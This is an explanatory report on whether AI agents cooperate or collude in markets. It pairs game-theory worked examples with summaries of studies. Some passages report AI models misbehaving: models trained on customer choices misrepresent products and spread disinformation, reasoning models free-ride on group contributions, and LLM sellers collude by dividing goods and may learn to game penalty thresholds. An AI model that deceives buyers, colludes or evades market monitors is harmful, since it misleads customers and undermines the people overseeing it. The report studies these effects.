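No policy can do better than −1.5, because the random variation always lowers the result by that much. With equal weights, the guiding rewards pull both agents towards 0, and the agents stop halfway to their best positions. With well-assigned weights, the guiding rewards pull each agent exactly to its best position. The swapped weights are just as varied and have the same average, but they pull each agent the wrong way and cancel the team reward completely. Varied weights therefore help only if each agent gets the weights that suit its role.

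The agents would also reach −1.5 with the team reward alone, so they don't need the guiding rewards to find the best outcome in this game. But well-assigned guidance speeds up learning. When the agents start at 0 and 0, the first small training step improves the team's result twice as much with this guidance as with the team reward alone. Speed matters more in realistic tasks, where the team may receive a reward only when it succeeds and has little else to learn from.

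Wang and colleagues train a planner for each agent to adjust that agent's weights according to the team's results. In a task where two agents have to cover two landmarks, the agents learned to favour different landmarks and succeeded every time. The best of three standard methods succeeded 80% of the time; all three gave every agent the same weights. In the same task, pushing the agents' weights too far apart slowed learning, and giving the guiding rewards too much influence made it unstable.

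A simpler version of the method gave weaker results in a traffic simulation. Cars from the north and east put a weight of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and cars from the south and west did the reverse. About 70% of cars crossed the junction successfully, compared with 69% for a standard learner, a difference well within the variation between runs. In a second test, an extra term kept the two groups' weights further apart. The share of cars that collided fell from 32% to 23%, but the number getting through each hour also fell, from 1,674 to 1,192.

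## Does cooperation survive competitive pressure?

A planner who controlled every agent's weight could choose the mix that worked best. In a market, each owner sets only its own agent's weight and wants that agent to earn as much as possible. In most markets with few sellers, an owner earns more from an agent whose weight differs from that of a self-interested agent, even though a self-interested agent pursues exactly what its owner wants.

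### The weight an owner would choose

Take the two sellers whose price after costs is 12 minus their total output. If their agents have weights w₁ and w₂, they make

q₁ = 12(1 − w₁)/D and q₂ = 12(1 − w₂)/D, where D = 4 − (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂).

An owner can earn more by giving its agent a goal other than the owner's profit alone. With both weights at 0, each seller makes 4 units and earns 16. If owner 1 sets a spiteful weight of −0.5 and owner 2 changes nothing, seller 1 makes 5.14 units and seller 2 cuts back to 3.43. Owner 1's profit rises to 17.6 and owner 2's falls to 11.8.

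The gain comes from the rival's retreat. Seller 2's best output is (12 − (1 + w₂)q₁)/2, so it makes (1 + w₂)/2 fewer units for each unit that seller 1 adds. This holds up the price of all seller 1's units, which is worth q₁(1 + w₂)/2 to owner 1. A self-interested agent takes its rival's output as given and overlooks this benefit, so it makes too little. A spiteful agent has another reason to make more: each extra unit takes q₂ away from the rival's profit, and the agent counts that as a gain of −w₁q₂. The owner does best when the spite exactly replaces the benefit the agent overlooks:

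−w₁q₂ = q₁(1 + w₂)/2.

Against a self-interested rival, owner 1's best weight is −1, which gives owner 1 a profit of 18 and leaves the rival with 9. But the other owner can choose a weight in the same way. When both do, the sellers produce equal quantities, so the condition becomes w = −(1 + w)/2, which gives w = −1/3. Each seller then sells 4.5 units at a price of 3 and earns 13.5.

Both owners would prefer to return to self-interest together, but neither gains by going back alone. Each cell gives owner 1's profit, then owner 2's.

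| | Owner 2 sets 0 | Owner 2 sets −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 sets 0 | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 |
| Owner 1 sets −1/3 | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose their agents' values. Prosocial weights are even less stable. If two owners both set the weight to 1/2, each earns 17.6, but if one switches to 0, that owner earns 23.0 and the other earns 11.5.

As the weights fall from 0 to −1/3, buyers' gain rises from 32 to 40.5 and total surplus rises from 64 to 67.5. On the shared pasture, where the algebra is the same, the same change increases the herd from 8 animals to 9 and reduces the herders' joint payoff from 32 to 27. Everyone is worse off in this case because there are no buyers to benefit.

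Economists first worked this out for human managers. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) study owners who write incentive contracts for their firms' managers. When the firms compete on quantity, owners reward extra production by more than the profit it brings in. The direction of this distortion matters more than the exact incentive used. If the owners in the worked market paid a bonus for each unit instead of setting a weight, they would each produce 4.8 units and earn a profit of 11.5. Fershtman and Judd also find that owners distort incentives less when costs are uncertain and more when the two firms' costs are correlated. Retailers that pool their data may end up with similar costs, so pooling could push them further from profit maximisation.

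### When rivals follow each other's prices

The sign of the best weight can reverse when agents set a price and let customers decide how much to buy, as most of the pricing agents in earlier sections do. Suppose two shops sell similar but not identical products. If p₁ and p₂ are their prices after costs, shop 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units. Two self-interested shops each charge 4 and earn 32.

If shop 1 raises its price, some of its customers move to shop 2, which can then charge more. Shop 2's best price is (12 + (1 + w₂)p₁)/4, so it raises its price by (1 + w₂)/4 for every 1 that shop 1 adds. Shop 1 gains from that increase, but a self-interested agent ignores it and charges less than would be best for its owner. A prosocial agent charges more because it values the customers it sends to its rival. If both owners choose their weights, w = (1 + w)/4, so w = 1/3.

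| Weight at both shops | Price after costs | Profit per shop | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 33.75 | 56.25 | 123.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 108 |

Economists call actions strategic substitutes if an increase by one side makes the other want to reduce its own, as with output in the first market, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to increase its own, as with these prices. In both examples, the weight the owners settle on equals the rival's response to a one-unit change, which is −1/3 for output and +1/3 for prices.

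Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, finds the same difference for managers. The incentives owners set make managers act more competitively than profit-maximising firms would when rivals compete on quantity, and more collusively when they compete on price. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, find that the attitudes evolution would favour also depend on whether the players' actions are complements or substitutes.

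Competitive pressure can therefore produce cooperation that harms buyers. In the example, each shop owner raises its agent's weight only to earn more, without contacting the other owner, and the price still rises by an eighth. Owners also do best with a positive weight in a joint project where each partner's effort makes the other's more productive, but there the result is welcome and harms no customers.

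### Whether the rival has to know

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) show in *What to maximize if you must* that the pattern is general. They let a player's goal differ from its true payoff by an adjustable amount, which could represent altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status. In almost every game with continuous choices, and for almost every kind of distortion, the player gets a higher true payoff with some distortion than with none.

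Their argument is that a small distortion affects a player's payoff in two ways. It moves the player slightly away from its best choice, which lowers its payoff very little because payoffs are nearly flat around that choice. It also changes what the other player does, which usually has a much larger effect. In the quantity market, suppose owner 1 sets a weight of −0.1. If the rival kept making 4 units, seller 1 would earn 15.96 instead of 16. But the rival cuts back to 3.87, and seller 1 earns 16.48. A weight of +0.1 would have lowered seller 1's profit.

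The main proof assumes that players can see each other's goals perfectly. When observation is noisy, Heifetz and colleagues could prove the result only for a specific example. If the rival learns nothing about the weight and keeps making 4 units, the spiteful owner loses 0.04, so self-interest is best.

Learning agents probably fall between these cases. A rival that learns from market results doesn't need to know an agent's objective, because it can adapt to the agent's output day after day. But the owner has to leave the weight unchanged for long enough, because rivals have little reason to adapt to an agent whose weight is reset every week.

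### Selection by imitation

Owners may never work out the best weight and may instead copy whichever agents have done well. Suppose many agents meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, and a share x of them cooperate. A cooperator earns 3x on average, and a defector earns 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x, which is 1 more for any x. If owners keep switching to the kind that earns more, cooperators die out. When almost all agents cooperate at first, the average payoff falls from nearly 3 to 1. Ng and Shen cite this result from CoopEval, the study of cooperation mechanisms mentioned earlier, where defecting strategies took over the population unless a mechanism stopped them. Every language model tested in that study defected without such a mechanism.

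Cooperators can survive competition if they meet each other often enough. If an agent meets its own kind with probability r and a random agent otherwise, cooperators earn 3r − 1 more than defectors, so they spread once r exceeds 1/3. This threshold equals the cooperation weight the game requires, because in both cases enough of the benefit of cooperating must return to the agent. Choosing partners by reputation is one way to raise r. Cooperators can also survive if defecting against a cooperator earns 2 instead of 4, which makes the game a stag hunt. They then earn more than defectors once they make up over half the population, although a smaller group of them still dies out.

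Whether cooperation survives also depends on which sellers owners compare. Heifetz and colleagues assume two large populations, one for each role, in which types with higher actual payoffs become more common. A seller then succeeds by earning more than others in the same role, who face different rivals. If owners instead copy the more profitable of the two sellers in their own market, the result changes. In the quantity market, both sellers get the same price, so the one that makes more units earns more as long as the price exceeds cost. Repeated copying, with occasional experiments, pushes output up to 12, where profits are zero, as they are at w = −1.

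The price market also ends at w = −1. At a price of 4, the shop with the slightly lower price earns slightly more than its rival, so copying drives the price down to 3. The weight of 1/3 would have earned both shops more, but copying eliminates it because a shop earns less than its rival if it alone has that weight. Shop 1's profit would rise from 32 to 32.1, while its self-interested rival's would rise to 33.5.

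Ranking agents against their direct rivals therefore protects buyers in both markets but does the most damage on the pasture, where the animals in a herd of 12 yield nothing. Ranking agents by their own profit can harm buyers where sellers set prices.

### Models trained to win customers

Businesses can also apply the pressure directly, by training an agent on what customers choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this way. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each picked the one they preferred. The model then trained on the majority's choice. A second training method also taught it to predict what the audience members thought of each text.

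After this second kind of training, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each text against its source for harmful content, and the table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
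| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

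Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. For Llama, misrepresentation rose from about 23 to 26 pitches per thousand. The paper's summary pairs this 14.0% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

Winning and lying are also less closely linked than the title suggests. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but barely sold more, at 50.5%. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

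In the one case El and Zou checked, people responded much as the simulated customers had. Participants shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. Neither audience could learn that a claim was false. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they never returned a product or avoided a dishonest seller the next time. The study also doesn't separate the effects of rivalry from those of persuasion, since a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model in the same way and might get the same false claims.

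This result still complicates the case for competition. Rivalry between sellers protects buyers from high prices, but it may also expose buyers who can't check a claim to false information.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

Firms also choose between ready-made models, and they tend to buy the more capable ones. *Corrupted by Reasoning* compared models from 2024 and early 2025 in groups of seven. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a pool, which grew by 60% before the group divided it equally. Each token contributed returns 0.23 to the agent that contributed it and 1.37 to the other six together, so contributing is worthwhile for an agent with a cooperation weight above 0.56. Agents could also join a group in which members spent further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. The prompts included the rules but no goal.

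| Model | Average contribution | Share giving 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

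The reasoning models (the last five rows) gave less than the other models. The explanation in o1-mini's output was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. People in the original experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average.

But the table doesn't show that reasoning itself causes free-riding, because the models differ in much more than how long they reason. Within o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, more reasoning went with higher contributions. Its payoff still fell, probably because its agents punished each other more, and each token spent on punishment also destroys three of the target's tokens. The high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run. Huang and colleagues' results for newer models give the original finding some support, although the reasoning models they tested often cooperated once they could make promises.

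The study also does not show which models a market would favour, because every group contained seven copies of one model. Groups of cooperative models earned more than groups of free-riders, so a firm that runs all the agents has good reason to choose cooperators. But in a mixed group, such as when a firm sends one agent to join strangers' agents, a free-rider would earn more than the contributors. If six agents contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free-rider gets 47.4 tokens from that stage and each contributor gets 27.4.

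### An altruist that profits

Supporters of prosocial agents can reply that altruism sometimes benefits the altruist, even when nobody returns the favour. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) gives an example in which two firms each send one unit of traffic to the same destination. Each firm has its own line and can send part of its traffic to the other firm's line, at a crossing cost of 1 per unit. A line has no delay until it is almost full, and then the delay climbs steeply, reaching 0.1 at one unit of traffic and 0.2 at 1.001 units.

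If both firms used only their own lines, each would pay 0.1. But a firm that moves a thousandth of its traffic to the other line eliminates its own delay and doubles its rival's. The rival responds by moving traffic too, and the selfish firms each end up sending almost half their traffic over the other's line. These shifts cancel out, so the lines are as full as before, but each firm now pays about 0.6, nearly all of it for sending traffic across.

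Suppose instead that firm 1 cares enough about firm 2 that it never sends traffic across. Firm 2 still moves its thousandth, but then has no reason to move more. Firm 1's cost is 0.2, a third of what it was when firm 1 was selfish. With a higher crossing cost and a steeper delay, the improvement can be arbitrarily large.

This reply needs several things to be true at once:

- The altruist must commit credibly. Firm 2 settles for a thousandth only because it expects no retaliation.
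- The players must be large. With many tiny users, none of them can shift the delay, and selfish routing wastes nothing here.
- The rival must adjust its behaviour to the altruist's.
- The weight must be high. Azad and Musacchio prove the result for an agent that cares more about the other firm's costs than about its own, which corresponds to a weight above 1.

Few owners would choose such a weight, and the rival's larger gain would deter many who might. Firm 2's cost falls from 0.6 to about 0.001, so the selfish firm gains more from firm 1's altruism than firm 1 does. An owner who looks only at their own firm's costs would keep the altruist, but one who copies the more successful firm would replace it, and both firms' costs would return to 0.6.

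### One cooperative agent among others

Language-model agents can also talk, so a cooperative agent may be able to persuade others to cooperate. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once*, using a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Before each of ten rounds, team members spoke in turn and then voted on whether their team would cooperate. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on cooperative arguments written by a stronger model and placed it on a team with four ordinary copies of Qwen. With this "seed" agent, the team cooperated in 62.2% of rounds, up from 24.8%. A team of five seeds cooperated in 95.6% of rounds.

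Much of the seed's effect came from its arguments. A seed that could only announce its vote raised cooperation to just 38%. A team with one agent trained on general reasoning instead cooperated in 41% of rounds, so some of the improvement may not come from cooperative training. The effect also varied with the story around the game. In a separate test with teams of five, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the choice was about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% when it was about tariffs.

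The effect partly outlasted the seed. After teams with one seed reached stable cooperation, the researchers replaced the seed with an ordinary agent, and cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%. The remaining agents could still see the previous round's result, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern without adopting a new norm.

Cooperation spread far less when agents dealt with each other in private. Hsing and colleagues added seeds to a simulation in which 100 agents bargain in pairs over two kinds of food and either side can break a deal. Trades between two ordinary agents succeeded 35% of the time without seeds, 30% when seeds made up two fifths of the population, and 38% when they made up half. These trades recovered late in the simulation only when seeds made up half the population, when 55% succeeded, compared with 18% without seeds. The researchers suggest that a seed has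 to reach ordinary agents before early refusals make them distrustful, which is harder one conversation at a time.

The team game leaves out the main difficulty for rival firms, which is winning over agents that work for someone else. The seed only has to persuade its own teammates, who share its team's result. In a further test, closer to the situation of rival firms, agents chose how much of their own money to put into a common pool. One seed raised the ordinary agents' contributions from 58.5% to 65.8%, and four seeds raised them to 73.4%.

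Persuasion can also reduce cooperation. When the researchers placed a seed trained to argue for defection among Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. An owner who knows this has reason to prefer an agent that other firms' agents can't persuade, but such an agent would also resist the cooperative seed. Among rival sellers, an agent that argues persuasively for restraint could also start a cartel.

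## Which rules keep cooperation useful and stop collusion?

Some market rules make cooperation the more profitable choice even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. An owner who fears that selfish agents will exploit a cooperative one can therefore seek protection in these rules rather than in the agents' values. *CoopEval* compares four: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. The operator of a trading platform could introduce such rules without controlling the agents that use it.

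### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, because it earns 4 instead of 3. Each of the four rules removes that gain in a different way.

In a repeated game, the same two agents meet again and remember what happened. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. If another round follows with probability δ, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if δ is at least 1/3. At 0.8, the value in *CoopEval*'s main experiments, a game lasts five rounds on average, so an agent can expect 15 from cooperating and 8 from defecting. This works only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in it, since no punishment could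 follow, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier round in turn.

Under reputation, agents change partners every round, but each new partner sees their record. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares this to buyers checking a seller's ratings. A defector loses only the cooperation of partners who know what it did. If each later partner knows with probability s, cooperation is worthwhile when s × δ is at least 1/3, so at δ = 0.8 about 42% of partners must know. A record of only an agent's own actions can also mislead, because an agent that defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself. *CoopEval* therefore tests a short record of the partner's own recent games and a long one that adds the games of its former partners, of their partners, and so on.

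Mediation lets agents delegate their choice to a third party. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent has delegated, delegating earns 3 and refusing earns at most 1. If the other agent hasn't delegated, the best reply is to defect, which is what the mediator does. An agent therefore never loses by delegating, even in a single round with a stranger. If the mediator cooperated for lone delegators too, the other agent could refuse to delegate, defect and collect 4.

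Contracts attach payments to actions. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 works, as long as someone can observe the defection and collect the money.

*CoopEval* proves one theorem for all four rules. Take any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. Each rule can then support the payoffs of the preferred outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which players would also want to carry out their threats. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the long record. In the proof, players follow a plan that leads to the preferred outcome, and any deviation sends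 them all back to the original equilibrium. Nobody gains by departing from that equilibrium alone, so the threat is credible. (If the record covers only a limited number of past rounds, as in the experiments, the proof gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium.)

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under these rules, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate. Under all four rules, it is still an equilibrium for every agent to defect, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with partners who will defect anyway, by delegating when nobody else does, or by accepting a contract that the others reject.

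### How language models used the rules

*CoopEval* tested which equilibrium agents reach, using six language models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas. These were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and a game in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus. Every model played every other model and was told only to maximise its own points. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the group then voted on which one to use.

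In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last row shows the average after a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace the others.

| Model | No rule | Repetition | Short record | Long record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
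| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average after selection | 0.02 | 0.99 | not tested | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average but also the widest gap between models. Payments move points between players, so both versions of Gemini earned more than full cooperation would have given them, while Claude, which was sometimes too generous, earned much less. GPT-4o and Qwen lowered mediation's average because they often failed to delegate even when the group had chosen a good mediator.

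Without a rule to support cooperation, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly, and lowered everyone's payoffs. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that used the rule well, and cooperation became almost universal. An owner who copies the most profitable agent can therefore do good or harm, depending on the rules that agent played under.

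Reputation did worst, although the theorem covers it too. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They also cooperated less when given the long record than the short one. They cooperated less when another round was more likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. Tewolde suggests that the rules differ in how easily an agent can see what to do. An agent can read the new payoffs in a contract, but it has to interpret a record, and these agents had no agreed standard for doing so. Tewolde also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each rule, so a better-designed reputation system might rank higher.

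### A market with disruptive traders

The ranking changed in a simulation that looks more like a market. Ng and Shen let 18 agents, all run by DeepSeek-V3, trade three goods. Each agent produces one good at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from every unit of the other two that it consumes. An agent that makes two units and swaps both therefore has a net gain of 4. The agents barter with seven to nine neighbours and can always send messages, but either side of a trade can take the other's goods without delivering its own.

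Each of eight conditions ran for 200 rounds. Four disruptive traders joined after round 50, another four after round 100 and eight more after round 150, bringing the disruptive traders to almost half the market. The figures are the average honest agent's total gains.

| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes trades that both sides hand over | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
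| Cutting links | Agents drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No added rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Pairs can sign for delivery, with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a running trust score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
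| Court | A victim pays 1 to complain, and a guilty trader pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Four of the seven rules left honest agents worse off than no rule. Most of the ranking had formed before the first disruptive trader arrived, so it reflects how much each rule hindered ordinary trade as well as how much protection it gave. Mediation was free, and agents used it for 58% of their trades. Contracts reduced the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717 because agents had to propose, review and sign each contract. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, the group voted once on a single contract, and payments followed automatically. The regulator produced the most equal gains, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07 compared with 0.22 under mediation (0 means perfect equality).

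Ng and Shen then tested the mediated market under stronger disruption. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350, but the market did not collapse, and honest agents gained on average in every round. The 1,556 comes from a market that already contained disruptive traders, so the total harm compared with an undisturbed market could be larger or smaller than 13.3%. Ng and Shen did not test the other rules under the stronger disruption, so mediation may not be the best defence against it. Each figure comes from a single run. In another version of the disruption, honest agents were 14% better off, which suggests that chance may account for some differences of this size.

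Cutting links came second, 12% above messages alone. Agents who could see public reputation scores gained 1,352 when they could also change partners and 1,105 when they couldn't. Dropping defectors makes cooperators more likely to meet each other, and in the prisoner's dilemma the probability of that has to exceed 1/3 for cooperators to spread. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes the same process in RepuNet, a system where agents with good reputations formed clusters and left defectors isolated. Without RepuNet, cooperation declined until it collapsed. Ng and Shen report that RepuNet raised cooperation in public-goods games from 19% to 85%. The agents mostly passed on praise, whereas people also spread complaints, so news of a cheat might travel slowly.

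### Buying a cooperation weight

Agents can also change each other's incentives by exchanging part of what they earn. If two agents each give a share m of their payoff to the other, each acts as if it had a cooperation weight of m/(1 − m).

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, look for the smallest share of reward that agents must hand over to make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the limit is a quarter. An agent that defects against a cooperator then keeps 3/4 of 4, which is 3, the same as it gets from mutual cooperation. If the agents hand over slightly more than a quarter, cooperation is strictly better. A quarter corresponds to the familiar weight of 1/3. Under such an agreement, universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. The agents still have to sign it, and they need a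 common currency and a way to enforce payment.

Larger groups can transfer much less of their income if they choose who pays whom. Suppose ten agents stand in a ring, and each can give up 1 to provide its neighbour with 3. To make cooperation worthwhile, each agent has to give away 75% of its income if it divides its transfers equally among the other nine, but only 25% if it pays just the neighbour whose cooperation it benefits from. But the smallest transfers aren't always fair. Willis and colleagues find that in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one agent's payoffs are three times the other's, these transfers leave both with the same income.

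Learning agents may not discover such an exchange by themselves. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Schmid, Kölle and Matheis trained pairs of agents in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate when the program always divided rewards equally, but they learned to defect when it did so only if both chose to share. The paper proposes a market where agents buy and sell shares in each other's rewards. In a numerical simulation with a broker setting the prices, each agent's holding in the other's rewards rose to 50% and cooperation followed.

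*Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) describes a second kind of market, in which one agent pays another for a particular action. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so any price between 1 and 3 benefits both.

Rival sellers could make the same deals. If the two sellers in the worked market each hand over a quarter of their profit to the other, total output falls from 8 to 7.2. Their joint profit rises from 32 to 34.6, while buyers' gain falls from 32 to 25.9.

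### The same rules can support a cartel

Suppose each of those sellers can make either 3 or 4 units. Each cell gives seller 1's profit, then seller 2's.

| | Seller 2 makes 3 | Seller 2 makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 makes 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| Seller 1 makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means restricting output. Both sellers prefer 18 to 16, so *CoopEval*'s theorem applies, and every rule that can stop herders from overgrazing can also support a cartel. The buyers lose 14 when the sellers cooperate, but they aren't players in the game, and the theorem depends only on the players' preferences.

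| What cooperation requires | Prisoner's dilemma above | The two sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition: chance of another round | at least 1/3 | at least 1/2 |
| Contract: payment by a lone defector | above 1 | above 2 |
| Exchange of income: share handed over | above 1/4 | above 2/5 |
| Mediation | a mediator both trust | a mediator both trust |

The sellers' mediator could be a firm that sets output for both sellers if both sign up, and competes on behalf of a seller that signs up alone. Cutting links could let members of a cartel shut a discounter out of a shared data pool. *CoopEval* warns that cooperation between agents that disregard others can amount to collusion, and Tewolde argues that evaluations should check who benefits and who bears the costs. A high cooperation score doesn't justify adopting a rule until someone has checked the rule's effect on outsiders.

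### Penalties triggered by market signals

One way to stop collusion is to make it unprofitable while still letting agents pursue their own profit. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a market with two language-model sellers and two goods, where earlier work had found that sellers divided the goods between them. They compared a market with no rules, one with a ban on collusion written into the prompt, and one with automatic penalties.

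In the last of these, a program checked the firms' public output figures for signs of coordination: firms that changed output together, firms whose output stayed unusually similar, a firm that dominated the output of one good, and a firm that concentrated on one good. Offenders received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that returned to competing could work off their penalties.

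Such a scheme deters a self-interested firm if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding.

Each of the two sellers above gains 2 per period from colluding. If the program catches them a fifth of the time, the penalty has to be at least 10 to make collusion unprofitable.

The table gives averages over 90 runs per condition, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings.

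| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the written ban had no reliable effect. When both sellers used GPT-5 Mini, the collusion level rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban. An owner's instruction not to collude may therefore do little to protect buyers.

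The threat alone did not deter the firms. The program issued 427 fines, and firms received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. The results also don't show how much buyers gained, because the collusion level measures how far the firms specialised and dominated individual goods, which is what the program punished. If two firms cut their output of both goods by the same proportion, buyers would pay more but the collusion level would not change. The program might detect that the firms' outputs had become similar, but identical firms that compete also make similar amounts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

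### Limits on what agents know

Hiding sellers' choices from each other should make collusion harder, because sellers can punish only the cheating they notice, but patient sellers can collude with very little information. Suppose each of the two sellers above notices the other's extra output with probability s per period and then competes permanently. The cartel holds if s is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is only 1 in 19 when δ, the chance of another period, is 95%. Secrecy would therefore have to be almost complete to break up such a cartel, unless false alarms set off price wars.

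What agents know also affects how well they trade when nobody is colluding. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models, each told to maximise its own gains. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. A program matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. A pair traded if the buyer's bid was at least the seller's asking price. The agents knew either everyone's exact values and costs or only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. The table shows what share of the possible gains the agents achieved.

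| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With exact information, sellers set asking prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in all but one. Suppose an item costs the seller 4 and is worth 10 to the buyer. A seller who knows the buyer's value may ask for 9, and a buyer who knows the seller's cost may bid 5. Because the bid is below the asking price, they don't trade, and they lose a gain of 6. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the matched pairs would have produced over 99% of the possible gains if they had all traded. All six tested pairings of different models also did worse with exact information, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

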